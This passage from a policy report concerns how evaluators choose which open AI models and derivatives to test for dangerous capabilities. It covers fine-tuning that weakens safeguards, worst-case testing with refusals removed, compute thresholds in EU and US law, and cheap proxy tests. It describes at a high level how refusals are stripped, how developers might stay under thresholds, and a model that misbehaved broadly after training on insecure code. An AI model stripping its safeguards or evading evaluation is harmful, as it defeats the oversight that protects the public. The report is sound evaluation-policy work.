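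Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *SafeGene* while developing a way to restore lost safeguards. They fine-tuned five open models on four ordinary tasks: sorting news by topic, rating the sentiment of reviews, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and answering yes-or-no questions. The average attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, then rose from 32.2% to 39.9%. The table gives each model's rate, averaged over three sets of harmful requests.

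| Model | Before fine-tuning | After, average of four tasks | After, lowest and highest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 42.9% | 36.2% to 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 51.0% | 45.9% to 60.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6% | 41.9% | 35.0% to 53.3% |
| GLM-4-9B | 23.1% | 23.7% | 20.2% to 27.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 40.2% | 34.1% to 44.8% |

Individual results varied widely around the average. Fine-tuning Qwen3-1.7B to rate reviews nearly doubled its attack success rate, while fine-tuning GLM-4-9B to sort news made it slightly safer. An evaluator who knew only that a derivative was "a light fine-tune for classification" could not have predicted either result.

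The absolute rates are less reliable than the direction of change, because an AI model judged which answers were harmful. When Wang, Kou and colleagues used a different judge on a sample from Qwen2.5-7B, it counted only 80 successful attacks in 2,400 answers from the fine-tuned versions, or about 3%, compared with 43% from the main judge. Even with the second judge, fine-tuning increased the number of successful attacks from 56 to 80.

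Both studies measured safeguards. They show that a derivative is often more willing than its parent to help with harmful requests, but not whether it has become more *able* to help. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) raise a common objection to judging a family by one member. They argue that a base model's evaluation does not transfer to its derivatives, because a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing are enough to remove its safety training. They cite a team that did this to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for under $200. This is a strong objection to any evaluation that passed a model because it refused. It is much weaker if the evaluators had already removed the refusals and found that the model still couldn't give dangerous help, because a derivative would then have to gain capability to invalidate the result.

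There is less evidence that fine-tuning adds dangerous capability, and it is more mixed. Specialist training made the small model in the *Cyber-Zero* experiment better at hacking, though still weak. Apertus 1.5 had far more additional training, between two and four trillion tokens of general material, but its hazardous-knowledge scores rose by only about two points. In 2025, before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a determined person could make a strong open model, which was not the aim of either project.

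### Arguing from the worst version

A bounding argument needs only two premises:

1. Evaluators made the most dangerous version of the model that they could, and it can't do serious harm.
2. Nobody will make a derivative that is materially more dangerous than theirs.

Let *h*(*W*) be the hazard of the evaluators' worst-case variant, *T* the level at which serious harm becomes feasible, and *m* an allowance for whatever the evaluators missed. The family is safe to clear if

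*h*(*W*) + *m* < *T*

Although no one can measure hazard this precisely, the formula shows that the hard part is *m*. Evaluators can estimate *h*(*W*) by testing, but they have to justify a value for *m* by argument, because it concerns methods that they didn't try and that may not exist yet.

Suppose the 20,000 distinct models in the invented case descended from 200 base models. At 40 full evaluations a year, testing every distinct model would take 500 years, while testing only the worst version of each base model would take five. These evaluations would take an unusual amount of work, though, because the evaluators would first have to create the worst version themselves, as an attacker would.

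### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, studied gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open models. They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could do a lot of further training but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate the attack, they used OpenAI's own training methods to bring the model's refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained the model further in biology, with a web browser, and separately in hacking exercises.

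They compared the results with o3, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model during much of the work, and with three open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI had already classed o3 as below "High," the level at which a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat.

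The biology training produced clear gains. On one set of written questions about making biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the tuned version beat the expert baseline. The tuned version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, despite training aimed at that weakness. It beat o3 by one point on one of the four in-house biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four more tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average.

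In hacking, by contrast, the extra training raised scores on professional-level exercises slightly, within the margin of error, and o3 scored higher on every test. In simulated networks that required a chain of steps, every model scored zero unless it got hints. The team also tried training on successful solutions from a forerunner of o3, and letting the model generate several actions and choose the best. Neither method added more than four percentage points.

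Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to the loss of refusals and the use of the browser. Neither helped with hacking, because the original model never refused the hacking tests and seldom found anything useful online. Most of its failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up too early, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively on general skills like these. This may explain the difference from *Cyber-Zero*. Specialist training probably adds more when the developer has left easy improvements unmade, so a bound would be safer to rely on for a heavily trained model than for a lightly trained one.

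According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, even after this malicious training. OpenAI also found that on most of the biology tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. Nobody had given those other models the same training, so their worst-case capabilities were probably higher than their scores show.

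OpenAI's conclusion relies on an inheritance argument as well as a bound. The tuned model was about as capable as o3 or less capable, and o3 was below High, so the tuned model was below High. If OpenAI had misjudged o3, the bound would fail too. There wasn't much room for error in biology, since OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a newer product, as High. The comparison with other open models is a weaker reason for release, because each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little to what is already available, even as the models as a group become more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and recommend considering absolute risk too.

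### Testing Apertus without its refusals

Xu and colleagues, who made Apertus 1.5, used a simpler version of the same idea. Anyone can train an open model to stop refusing requests, so they wanted to know how useful their models would be for dangerous purposes after that training. For each release candidate, they prepared a version with the refusals removed, tested it by hand, and gave outside evaluators access to it. The manual tests covered chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons, among other harms. A single severe and likely risk could block the release.

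The published scores support the decision not to rely on refusals. The smaller released model complied with only 1.3% of direct harmful requests, but with 31.5% when testers used jailbreaks written by people. On a set of requests that look harmful but mostly aren't, it refused 3.6% after its first round of instruction training and 81.5% after the later alignment stages. The project publishes checkpoints from each stage of training, so a user who wants fewer refusals may not need to remove them from the final model and could download an earlier checkpoint instead.

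The manual results are harder to assess because the team provides the review only on request and keeps its criteria private, since they could help an attacker. Both models were released, so presumably neither review found a reason to block them. The technical report describes the removal of refusals but no specialist training like OpenAI's. The result is therefore a good bound on the risk from derivatives that are only more willing to comply than the original, but a weaker one for derivatives trained to be better at a dangerous task. That may be enough for models of this size, which are well behind the frontier. Xu and colleagues regard limited capability as the main defence against misuse of Apertus.

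### How a bound can fail

Someone may later get more out of a model than its evaluators did. OpenAI's researchers used simple scaffolds and acknowledged that more elaborate ones had improved results elsewhere. They also estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional hacking exercises with 367 attempts at each. Somebody searching for flaws in downloaded software could make that many attempts, although an intruder on a live network would probably be noticed first. The UK AI Security Institute later found that models were still improving after 50 million tokens, which also suggests that *m* should be large for cyber.

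The best way to account for improving methods is to give every bound an expiry date. When a better scaffold or training method appears, evaluators can use it to retest the base model and update the bound for the whole family, which takes far less work than testing each derivative. But a developer can't withdraw open weights that people have already downloaded if the bound turns out to be wrong, so the margin at release has to cover several years of improvement in methods. That is a demanding standard, and I know of no good way to calculate the margin.

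An attacker might also have specialist data or tools that the evaluators lacked. OpenAI's hacking exercises included no real unpublished software flaws, and OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's original training data, which an attacker might try to put back. Some evidence suggests that restoring the biology data wouldn't achieve much. OpenAI had not filtered o4-mini's biology data in the same way, yet gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini on biology tests once both models had stopped refusing. Wallace and colleagues also point out that assembling some of their data took more expertise than a novice would have, so the bound may overstate what novices could do.

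That last reply is weaker than it looks, because one skilled group can train a derivative and publish the weights for any novice to download. The evaluators therefore have to match the most skilled person who is willing to publish, not the typical misuser. Their data also goes out of date. Training on a stronger model's solutions didn't help gpt-oss with hacking in 2025, but the models available as teachers in late 2026 are far more capable. Evaluators also shouldn't extend the bound to merges with another family or to newly connected biological design tools, which still need their own tests.

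Loss of control needs separate treatment. OpenAI's study left out self-improvement because the model was not close to the High threshold for it. If a model is too weak to cause harm on its own, its derivatives will be too. For stronger models, the risk depends heavily on what the model tends to do, and training can change this in unexpected ways. Fraser and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues in which training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave on unrelated questions. Evaluators can remove refusals and add skills, but it is much less clear how they could produce the worst set of tendencies a derivative might acquire.

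A bound is most useful when the worst-case variant is harmless, because evaluators can then clear thousands of derivatives at once. If the variant is dangerous, they learn that some derivative could be dangerous, but not which of the existing ones are. This will happen more often as open models improve, and Wallace and colleagues expected that even small ones might eventually reach High.

Once a base model has failed, its derivatives differ mainly in how much work they save an attacker. Evaluators can still compare them on this if they recorded what each step of the preparation added. In OpenAI's biology tests, most of the gain came from removing refusals and adding a browser. A derivative of such a model that has no refusals and runs with a browser is already close to the worst case. A compressed copy that still refuses is further from it, but only by a few hundred dollars of training.

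## Rules that trigger a full evaluation

Even if evaluators test the worst version of each base model, someone still has to decide which base models to test, and when. Laws and company policies mostly do this with a *trigger*, a condition fixed in advance that obliges someone to run a test. A trigger applies to each model separately, so 5 models could meet it or 500, regardless of how many the evaluators can handle. With a ranking, a team that can manage 40 full evaluations a year takes the top 40. But a trigger can bind a developer who would rather not test, because outsiders can in principle check whether the developer met the condition. Chemical regulators have used production volume as a trigger.

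### Counting training compute

Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York all chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give two ways to estimate it. A developer can start from the hardware:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* the time they ran in seconds, *H* the most operations each chip can do per second, and *U* the share of that peak the developer achieved. For many language models, the developer can also start from the model itself:

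*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

*P* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens of training text. The factor of 6 is there because each token takes about two operations per weight to pass forward through the network, and about four more on the way back, when the training software calculates how to correct the weights. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

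Training compute appeals to lawmakers mostly for practical reasons. Developers have to book their chips before a large training run, so they know roughly how much compute they will use before there is a model to test. Compute also combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, and it doesn't depend on how hard anyone tried to get good answers out of the model. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability but considers it the most suitable measure at present.

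Compute thresholds also tend to single out rich developers. On the Commission's assumptions about Nvidia's H100 chip, 10²⁵ operations take about 5.6 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $11 million, and 10²⁶ operations would cost about $112 million. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the higher threshold would probably apply to companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

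For a model near the EU's compute threshold, the rules on what to count can determine whether it crosses. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer counts the compute used for pretraining, fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data, including any samples it discarded. It leaves out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of any larger model whose outputs the new model learned from. For a merged model, it includes the compute that went into the weights being combined. Read literally, this means that someone could merge two unrelated models of 6 × 10²⁴ operations each on an ordinary computer and, within minutes, have a model over the threshold. The Commission probably did not intend this.

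### The legal lines

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Main duties | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report incidents | Publish a safety framework and reports on models, report incidents | Similar to California's, with some additions |
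| Modified models | The modifier takes on the duties only above a third of the original compute | Compute for later modifications adds to the total | Follows California's definition |
| Status in December 2026 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 |

Only the EU's law directly requires an evaluation of the model. The two American laws mainly require developers to disclose how they manage risk, which encourages testing.

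The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing this threshold or learning that the model will pass it. The developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, for example with actual or forecast benchmark results, but must meet the extra duties while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission won't exempt a model because of its safeguards, which makes sense because fine-tuning can remove them.

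The Commission can also designate a model below the numerical threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has been able since August to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

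The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, notes that legislators amended the Act in 2026 and that it will take full effect in 2028. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the compute threshold as 10²⁵, which the Commission can adjust as technology changes.

**Modified models in the EU.** A developer's own later versions count as the same model from the start of pretraining, so a new checkpoint doesn't restart the process, but the developer has to keep assessing the risk throughout. When someone else modifies the model, the Commission's indicative criterion is that they become responsible for the new model if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If they can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

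Very few derivatives come near this threshold. For a full fine-tune, a third of the compute means about a third as many tokens as the original training. If the original used 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is 5 trillion. Removing the model's refusals with 500 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes half a million tokens, one ten-millionth of the threshold. Even the attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss, with a million dollars to spend, could buy only about 9 × 10²³ operations at $2 an hour, roughly a quarter of the fallback threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently qualify and describes the rule as "primarily forward-looking".

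The rule looks less careless given the Commission's reason for it, which is that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the one-third threshold will change the risk. This implies that the original developer should foresee how smaller modifications will change it, including the removal of refusals. If so, the EU's treatment of derivatives depends heavily on the original developer having tested a worst-case variant. It works badly for an open model whose developer did that test poorly, or whose original compute was below 10²⁵.

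**California and New York.** SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and modifications, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Read literally, even a light fine-tune of a model above that threshold could also count as a frontier model. This should matter little in practice, because the heaviest duties fall only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that a state department must review the definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature.

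New York's law started out broader. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, as well as models distilled from them for more than $5 million (A&O Shearman, *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026 that closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law adopts California's definition of covered models. The distillation provision therefore appears to be gone, which is a pity because distillation is one of the easier ways to get a capable model with little training compute.

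### Triggers that developers set for themselves

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* adds a second layer of triggers below the legal threshold. Companies that sign it have to run lighter-touch evaluations at "trigger points" that they choose and justify themselves. In the Future of Life Institute's edition, the suggested bases for these points include elapsed time, training compute, stages of development, user access, inference compute (the computing a model uses to answer) and affordances (roughly, what the model has the tools and permissions to do). This list is much better than training compute alone, because it covers changes that don't alter the model's weights. An earlier draft, as quoted in Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”*, suggested an assessment at, for instance, every two- to four-fold increase in effective compute, but the final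 text lets the company choose the interval.

*Effective compute* is an attempt to count better algorithms as well as more chips. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, defined it by performance. If a new model does as well on the relevant tasks as the old one would have done with four times its training compute, its effective compute has risen fourfold. Anthropic required a comprehensive assessment when either of two conditions held:

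- A model showed at least a fourfold increase in effective compute on automated tests in risky domains.
- Six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, unless Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer asked for it. Each model was compared with the last one that had received a comprehensive assessment, so small improvements counted cumulatively. The time condition was a useful backstop, because an unchanged model can become more dangerous as people learn to use it better. The two conditions were also reasonably well matched in timing. Anthropic's current policy gives an illustrative rate of progress of ninefold a year in effective compute. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month condition would usually have been met first.

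The rule's weakness was how it measured progress. Anthropic admitted that tracking effective compute was an open research question, and that it used calendar time because it had no metric for elicitation. The definition also referred to pretrained models, while a growing share of new capability came from later training.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 2026, has no such numbers. It requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models, and lets it analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model used internally could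 pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those models. This improves coverage by including some models the public never sees, although "significantly" is harder for an outsider to check than "fourfold".

In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 version instead requires a risk assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model, and again for later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

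OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also relies on judgment. It applies to any deployment with "a plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold whose risks the company hasn't already addressed. Its examples include every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, agents that substantially extend what AI can do, major changes such as releasing a model's weights, and small updates with surprisingly large gains. If OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or compresses a model that is below the High threshold, the resulting model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to think capability has risen significantly. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a deployment, the company's Safety Advisory Group decides.

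A covered model first gets automated tests. The advisory group can then ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study, which is much closer to a full evaluation. The rule for which models are covered is somewhat circular, because OpenAI has to estimate whether a model could be dangerous before deciding whether to measure how dangerous it is. Any trigger based on capability has this problem, which is why lawmakers like compute thresholds despite their faults.

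OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for legal purposes, covers models that fall under California's and the EU's definitions, so unlike the Preparedness Framework, it depends on their compute thresholds. The code commits signatories to lighter-touch tests throughout a model's life, but OpenAI's framework says only that the company "may from time to time" run them, for example when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risk has changed. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update its report on its most capable models. It can skip the update if capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. The exception for unchanged capabilities is reasonable only if OpenAI checks them with the latest scaffolds, because better scaffolds can improve a model's results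 without changing its weights.

### GPT-4.1 and GPT-5

One dispute over a judgment-based trigger concerns GPT-4.1. OpenAI released it to software developers in April 2025 without a system card, the document in which it normally reports a model's safety tests. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so wouldn't get a separate card. The current version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published the day after the release, covers "every frontier model" that the company plans to deploy externally, but it gives examples of frontier models rather than a definition.

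Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told TechCrunch that system cards were the industry's main tool for transparency, but that companies chose whether and when to issue them. Another critic, Thomas Woodside of the advocacy group Secure AI Project, argued that GPT-4.1's improvements made a report more important. OpenAI was advertising the model as much better than GPT-4o at programming, a skill that overlaps with hacking.

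OpenAI gave a fuller answer in May, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with it and did not surpass o3 in intelligence, so the safety considerations were different from those for a frontier model. OpenAI also included GPT-4.1 in a new public page of safety results, which covered topics such as harmful content, jailbreaks and factual errors, but not whether the model could help build a weapon.

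Heidecke's reply is an inheritance argument, and it may well have been right. OpenAI had assessed o3 and found it below High, and a generally weaker model was unlikely to be more dangerous. A full evaluation of GPT-4.1 would probably have been a poor use of the company's limited staff. But the argument depends on a comparison of the two models on dangerous skills, which OpenAI had not published. Calling GPT-4.1 "not a frontier model" also ranks it against all models, while the argument requires only that one assessed model be at least as dangerous in each relevant respect. A page or two of results on biology and hacking would have settled most of the dispute. Without a system card, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had run the tests.

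The GPT-5 system card of August 2025 handled a similar problem better. GPT-5 was a family that included a fast model, a slower reasoning model and smaller versions. OpenAI treated the main reasoning model as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. The main text focused on the two principal models, and an appendix reported evaluations of the smaller ones. This kept most of the effort on the strongest models while leaving some public record for the rest. An appendix like this seems a sensible minimum for any model that a developer decides not to evaluate fully, provided it includes a few tests of dangerous skills.

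### What a compute line misses

A trigger based on training compute is poor at detecting changes made after training. A larger token budget or a connection to biological design tools can improve a model's results without adding to its training compute. In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI also noted that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before. Training compute has therefore become a weaker indicator of danger since lawmakers drafted these rules.

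Distillation creates a larger gap. Suppose a teacher model with a trillion weights writes a trillion tokens of training text for a student with 10 billion weights. Writing the text takes 2 × 10²⁴ operations, at two per weight for each token, and training the student takes another 6 × 10²². Under the European Commission's guidelines, the developer counts both but leaves out the teacher's training, so the total is about a fifth of the EU's line. If the developer makes the text public, only the student's 6 × 10²² counts. The student might still be much weaker than its teacher, but its compute is a poor guide to how much weaker.

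Small specialised models can fall outside the rules for another reason. The EU's duties apply to general-purpose models, so a model that only designs proteins may be exempt however much compute its developer used. California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or behind the frontier, may come to pose catastrophic risk and that the state may then need more legislation. One remedy is a lower compute threshold for dangerous subjects. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a general reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations but lowered it to 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A threshold a thousand times lower would cover more harmless models, but biological models are few enough that this might be tolerable.

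Developers can also aim for a total just under the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, so a developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ in good faith could have used slightly more than 10²⁵. A developer that wanted to avoid the duties could also stay within the rules by spending more on better data, distillation or inference, which would give much of the same benefit while adding less to the total. A model at 9 × 10²⁴ is about as dangerous as one at 1.1 × 10²⁵, so the evaluator's own list should include models near the threshold regardless of their legal status. The Commission can designate such models, but somebody has to notice them first.

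The opposite problem is that too many models cross the threshold. In their statement in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the code, the chairs who led its drafting warned that the 10²⁵ threshold might soon fail to capture only the most advanced models. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years, whereas they had written the code for about 5 to 15 developers. At 20 business days each, 300 full evaluations would take a single team 24 years. The chairs urged the Commission to raise the threshold, consider measures of capability, let developers contest the presumption quickly, or limit its enforcement to risks specific to the frontier. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said the chairs had also publicly suggested raising the threshold to 10²⁶.

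Raising the threshold tenfold would shorten the queue, but it would also exempt models from evaluation that are no less dangerous than before. Defining systemic risk *relatively*, as capabilities that match the most advanced models, has the same fault, because a dangerous model is still dangerous after the frontier moves past it. A fixed threshold followed by a cheap screening test seems better than a threshold that rises to match the number of available evaluators. Developers of models above the threshold would have to run the test, and experts would use the results to choose which models to examine.

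### Testing during training

Evaluations triggered only at release don't cover the months when the developer already has the model. Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out that a misaligned model could do harm in that time. Someone could also steal the weights. Testing earlier also gives the developer more time to prepare safeguards before launch. Under OpenAI's framework, the company selects a checkpoint to assess during development if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

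Training moves faster than evaluation. Suppose a run uses 10²⁶ operations over 100 days at a steady rate, and the developer plans to test the model at 10²⁵ operations and at every doubling after that.

| Day of training | Operations so far | A four-week evaluation would end on |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 × 10²⁵ | Day 38 |
| 20 | 2 × 10²⁵ | Day 48 |
| 40 | 4 × 10²⁵ | Day 68 |
| 80 | 8 × 10²⁵ | Day 108 |

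The second evaluation would overlap with both the first and the third, and the fourth would finish after training had ended. By the time the team had results for the day-20 checkpoint, the current model would have had 2.4 times as much training. Testing at every fourfold increase would halve the number of evaluations but leave none after day 40. Evaluators can't remove these delays by working harder, and Inference Magazine argues that the problem is getting worse because drawing out a model's abilities now takes substantial time and computing. A more realistic plan is to run an automated screen at every milestone, with a full evaluation whenever the screen shows a marked change and on one late checkpoint regardless. The developer could also pause the run while it waits for a potentially worrying result, but this would be expensive.

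Compute alone is a poor guide to which checkpoints to save for testing. Pretraining adds knowledge, but a model fresh from pretraining follows instructions badly and will look weaker than it is unless evaluators first give it basic fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, can quickly make it much better at using tools. Safety training then hides some of what the model can do. Evaluators should therefore take a checkpoint at the end of each stage, and extra ones during any long period of reinforcement learning. For the full evaluation, the best choice is usually the strongest late checkpoint with its refusals removed. If the developer keeps training after that, it needs another screen to show that the released model isn't much more capable than the one tested.

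Someone also has to make sure that the developer doesn't choose an unusually weak checkpoint for testing. The choice can determine the result, as the two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview showed. The draft EU code would have had developers define and document their milestones before training started, which is still good practice and takes very little effort. Evaluators could then ask for the checkpoint that the plan specified, along with the screening scores of the checkpoints just before and after it, which would help show whether it was unusually weak.

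## Cheap tests and other indicators of dangerous capability

A compute threshold can leave hundreds of models to test, and it exempts nearly every derivative model. To choose among the models in either group, evaluators need something much quicker than a full evaluation but more closely related to dangerous capabilities than training compute is. They can use a *proxy indicator*, something easy to observe that predicts a dangerous capability, such as a score on a set of exam questions, a line in a model's documentation or a statistical pattern in its weights.

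### What makes a proxy valid

A proxy is valid for triage if it predicts full evaluation results for the kind of model that evaluators are screening, at their cutoff score. An exam that sorts ordinary chat models well might not work on models fine-tuned for a single task. A test that separates weak models from strong ones might not separate the strong ones from each other, which is the choice evaluators have to make.

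Researchers often report a proxy's accuracy as a rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. A proxy can have a high rank correlation and still put the most dangerous models in the wrong order. Suppose a proxy ranks the seven least dangerous of ten models correctly but reverses the top three. Its rank correlation with true danger is 0.95, but if evaluators send only its top two models to experts, they will miss the most dangerous one.

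Correlations based on a handful of models can also largely disappear when researchers add more. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined tests of how safely AI agents behave. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of agents' actions are safe. The share of harmless records that a model judged correctly had a correlation of 0.85 with its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, across the first nine models, but only 0.16 across twenty. Many of the studies below used fewer than twenty models.

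*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a minimum standard for using safe tasks as proxies for dangerous ones. Before researchers apply a proxy to unfamiliar tasks, they should show that it explains more than a quarter of the variation in results on similar tasks they did not use to build it. Testing on similar tasks first is sensible, but the threshold is low. A proxy that just meets it has a correlation of about 0.5 with the real result, which is too weak to clear an individual model.

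### General benchmarks and short automated tasks

The table gives each indicator's rough cost and the access it requires. The dollar figures are based on prices for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026). Small open models would usually cost less.

| Indicator | Cost per model | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| General benchmark scores | A dollar or two for 100 questions | Ability to query the model |
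| Multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge | About $10 for 1,700 questions | Ability to query the model |
| Short automated tasks | $0.40 to $1.90 a task, plus set-up | The same, plus a safe environment with tools |
| Comparison with an assessed model | Up to several days of work | Both models, or the older one's results under the same conditions |
| Training-data descriptions and model cards | Minutes of reading | None, if the publisher wrote them |
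| Signs in the weights | Little computing for a statistical detector | The weights |
| Signs in internal activity | Running the model, plus building a detector | The weights |

Song and colleagues tested whether models' answers to cheap questions can predict their scores on four expensive agent benchmarks, in which a model works through many steps to repair software, write tests or research a question. For each benchmark, they chose 100 questions from a pool of almost 60,000 on skills such as reasoning and planning. They predicted each of the 14 models' scores using a formula fitted to the other 13. The predictions were off by an average of 3.8 percentage points, ranked 84% of pairs of models correctly, and cost less than 1% as much as running the benchmarks.

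On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, the predictions were off by only 2.1 points, but the rank correlation was 0.67, the lowest of the four tests. The models probably scored so close together that small errors could change their order. Such errors would cause the same problem in triage whenever many candidates score close to the screen's cut-off.

Of the 100 questions used to predict SWE-bench Verified scores, 65 tested understanding of images, although the benchmark contains only text. Song and colleagues' method selected them because they separated frontier models well, whereas most of the models could already answer the simpler coding questions. This works as long as models that are good at visual puzzles are also good at programming, and fine-tuning a model only on code could break that pattern. Song and colleagues warn that prediction errors may grow for models unlike the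 14 they used, which are common on public hubs.

*PACE* predicts one benchmark from another, and none of the benchmarks measures harm. There is much less evidence that agent benchmarks predict real danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on industry practice, lists software repair as an indicator of autonomous ability and capture-the-flag exercises as an indicator of hacking ability, but it cautions that the exercises cover only limited aspects of real cyber threats. Short tasks are cheap partly because evaluators stop them early, so a quick run may mainly show which models work fast.

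General scores are more useful for ruling models out. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers typically let a model skip further assessment if they expect it to stay well below the frontier on broad indicators, such as graduate-level science questions. During training, before a model can answer questions properly, developers can measure how well it predicts the next word of scientific text. A tiny model that does badly on all these measures is very unlikely to be able to guide someone through a biological attack, unless its developer trained it for a specialised scientific task.

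### Tests of hazardous knowledge

WMDP, the test that the makers of Apertus used, consists of multiple-choice questions with four options on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber threats. It has 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. A model that guesses at random will get about 25% right.

A tester can score a multiple-choice test without having the model write an answer. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the usual method, in which software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the four answer labels and takes the most probable one. The model therefore can't refuse, although refusal training may still shift the probabilities. The tester needs access to those probabilities, which is possible with open weights but not through many commercial services. According to the report, a difference in scores reflects knowledge under forced choice and does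 not directly establish a difference in the ability to misuse chemicals.

*Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) shows how precise such a test can be. CWM, a programming model, answered 64.6% of the chemistry questions correctly, compared with 65.9% for Qwen3-Coder and 73.3% for gpt-oss-120b. Each figure had a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the testers could conclude that CWM knew less chemistry than gpt-oss-120b, but not whether it knew less than Qwen3-Coder. To reduce the margin to one point, they would have needed about 20 times as many questions, or more than 8,000.

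Models can also get some WMDP answers right without knowing the subject. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of removing hazardous material from training data, notes that a model can exploit shortcuts in the biology questions, so it also uses subsets chosen to prevent this.

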